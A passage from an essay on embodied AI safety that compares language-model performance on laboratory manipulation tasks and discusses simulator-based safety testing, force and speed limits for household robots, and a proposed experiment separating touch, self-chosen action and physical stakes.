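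Gao and colleagues took over parts of the work on five of the tasks to find out what held the models back. The table shows how often three of the models then succeeded. The last row covers 27 tasks because it needs no laboratory.

| What the model still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a written method | 20% | 0% | 0% |
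| Choose a method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from given readings | 96% | 96% | 100% |

The models could do the physics almost perfectly, and written instructions didn't help them handle objects. Giving them exact distances and software that planned paths around obstacles raised success by at most 10 percentage points across the benchmark. Contact failures, in which objects slipped from the gripper or tipped over, made up 45 to 62 per cent of failures for the four weaker models and 19 to 28 per cent for the three strongest. The strongest models also hit things with the arm or put parts down in the wrong place.

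Text hadn't taught these models to handle things, which is a fair point in favor of bodily experience, but the remedies that worked didn't require the models to gain that experience themselves. In the third row of the table, ready-made commands carried out every operation without failing. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues extracted skills such as grasping and placing from the strongest models' successful runs and gave them to the four weaker models. The weaker models' success on the 30 measurement tasks rose by 10 to 27 percentage points. Gao and colleagues suggest that models could also train in the laboratory, but they didn't try it.

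The benchmark measures success, so a model that knocks something over loses marks only if that makes the run fail. But the model must put back whatever it moved, unless the task calls for the change. The three strongest models failed at this step in 21 to 45 per cent of the runs that reached it. Like Ni and colleagues' robot with the toaster, they could achieve the goal and leave other things out of place.

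### What safety tests leave out

Many tests don't measure how well a robot recovers from an accident. In a simulator, a robot that knocks over a jug usually gets a fresh jug for the next run, so its score doesn't depend on whether it could have picked the jug up, kept people away from the broken glass or called for help. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such resets can make robots look better at recovering than they are, especially if a test leaves out lasting damage and the cost of repairs. They also want tests to measure how severe the harm is, how long the robot takes to notice a problem and how often people have to step in. Some newer tests cover part of this. IS-Bench, for example, examines how an agent responds to hazards that develop while it works.

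Simulated scores may also understate the harm. Feng and colleagues note that simulators commonly assume well-calibrated sensors and fixed delays. On a real robot, worn gears and heat can make the arm stray from its path and hit harder, and a delayed signal can make it react late. This caution applies to every figure in Tayal and Nambi's table.

The survey proposes five grades of severity, adapted from a vendor's white paper, from an error with no physical effect (S1) to severe injury, death or comparable irreversible harm (S5). This scale would be better than counting every contact alike, but it is still coarse. S4 covers all damage and injury short of severe harm, as well as near misses that require intervention, so a bruised tomato and a pinched finger get the same grade.

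### Limits that need no learning

An engineer can also limit a robot's force, speed and area of movement without training it. *VLSA* (2025) proposes adding explicit constraints of this kind that operate while the robot is in use. It argues that they are necessary because training with penalties makes safety a soft objective, meaning that the robot will usually avoid harm but nothing stops it when its network produces a dangerous movement.

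The reliability of such a constraint depends heavily on how much it relies on perception. A cap on motor speed works whatever the camera shows. A filter that steers the arm around a vase needs the vase's location, and *SafeDojo* notes that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are hard to provide in an ordinary home. Filters can also interfere with the task. In Tayal and Nambi's test of finding a place in a house, a robot with a vision-based filter had the lowest safety cost, at 1.2, but its safe success rate was only 24 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the robot that had no protection.

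| Safeguard | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit | Hard squeezing and pushing, even of unfamiliar objects | Objects that break below the limit, and drops |
| Speed limit | Violent impacts | Slow crushing, spills and burns |
| Workspace limit | Anything out of the robot's reach | Everything within reach, and objects it throws or drops |
| Trained avoidance | Harms that depend on the object or situation | Harms absent from its training, and occasional lapses |

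A force limit that protects people may not protect more fragile things. The robot standard allows 140 newtons against a trapped hand, almost 19 times the force that damages a firm tomato. Lowering the limit for the whole robot would protect the tomato but stop the robot from lifting a heavy pan. A household robot therefore needs to adjust its grip to the object, whether it learns to do this or an engineer programs it.

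A robot can also do harm without exceeding any physical limit. Eide and Holt describe a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. If the robot isn't authorised to give medicine, it should refuse and call a nurse, but it could hand over the syringe gently without breaking any limit on force or speed. They argue that current robot standards cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether the robot should act at all. Their company is developing a certification scheme, so they have an interest in saying this, but the distinction is sound. A sense of touch wouldn't help the robot here, because the syringe feels the same whether or not the resident should have it.

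Feng and colleagues recommend using both kinds of protection, with limits on force, speed and workspace that work independently of the learned policy. A limit inside the same program as the policy can fail when that program fails. Stopping a robot isn't always safe, however, because a robot that has to balance may fall on someone if its power goes off.

### Separating the parts of experience

None of these comparisons isolates the separate effects of contact sensing, the robot's own actions and its having something at stake. Physical Intelligence gave its robot more data as well as more practice. Tayal and Nambi kept the amount of practice the same and varied the feedback about harm. *SafeDojo* comes closest to a controlled comparison of training methods, but its policies also learned from different examples of harm, and none had a body at stake.

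Some of the experiments described earlier come closer to isolating one part of bodily experience. Kim and colleagues compared a camera alone with a camera plus a touch sensor, using the same kind of labels for both. Maass switched a pain signal on and off in simulated machines that could break permanently. Neither experiment varied whether the agent chose its own actions.

A laboratory could test all three parts by training grippers to handle tomatoes. It would use eight groups, one for each combination of parts, with the same number of grasps and the same bruise labels. Half of the groups would receive force readings. Half would choose their own grips, while the others repeated the grips a partner had chosen, like the kittens in the gondola. To test the effect of own stakes, half would have soft fingertips that stayed torn, while the researchers replaced the others' after every grasp. All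 would get new fingertips for the final test, so that torn ones didn't distort the count.

If one of the three parts reduced bruising from 2 per cent of grasps to 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 2,300 test grasps with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. All eight groups would contribute to each comparison, so the whole test would take about 4,600 grasps, or under 40 hours at two a minute. The training would take longer, because the laboratory would need several separately trained copies in each group so that one lucky or unlucky run didn't decide the result.
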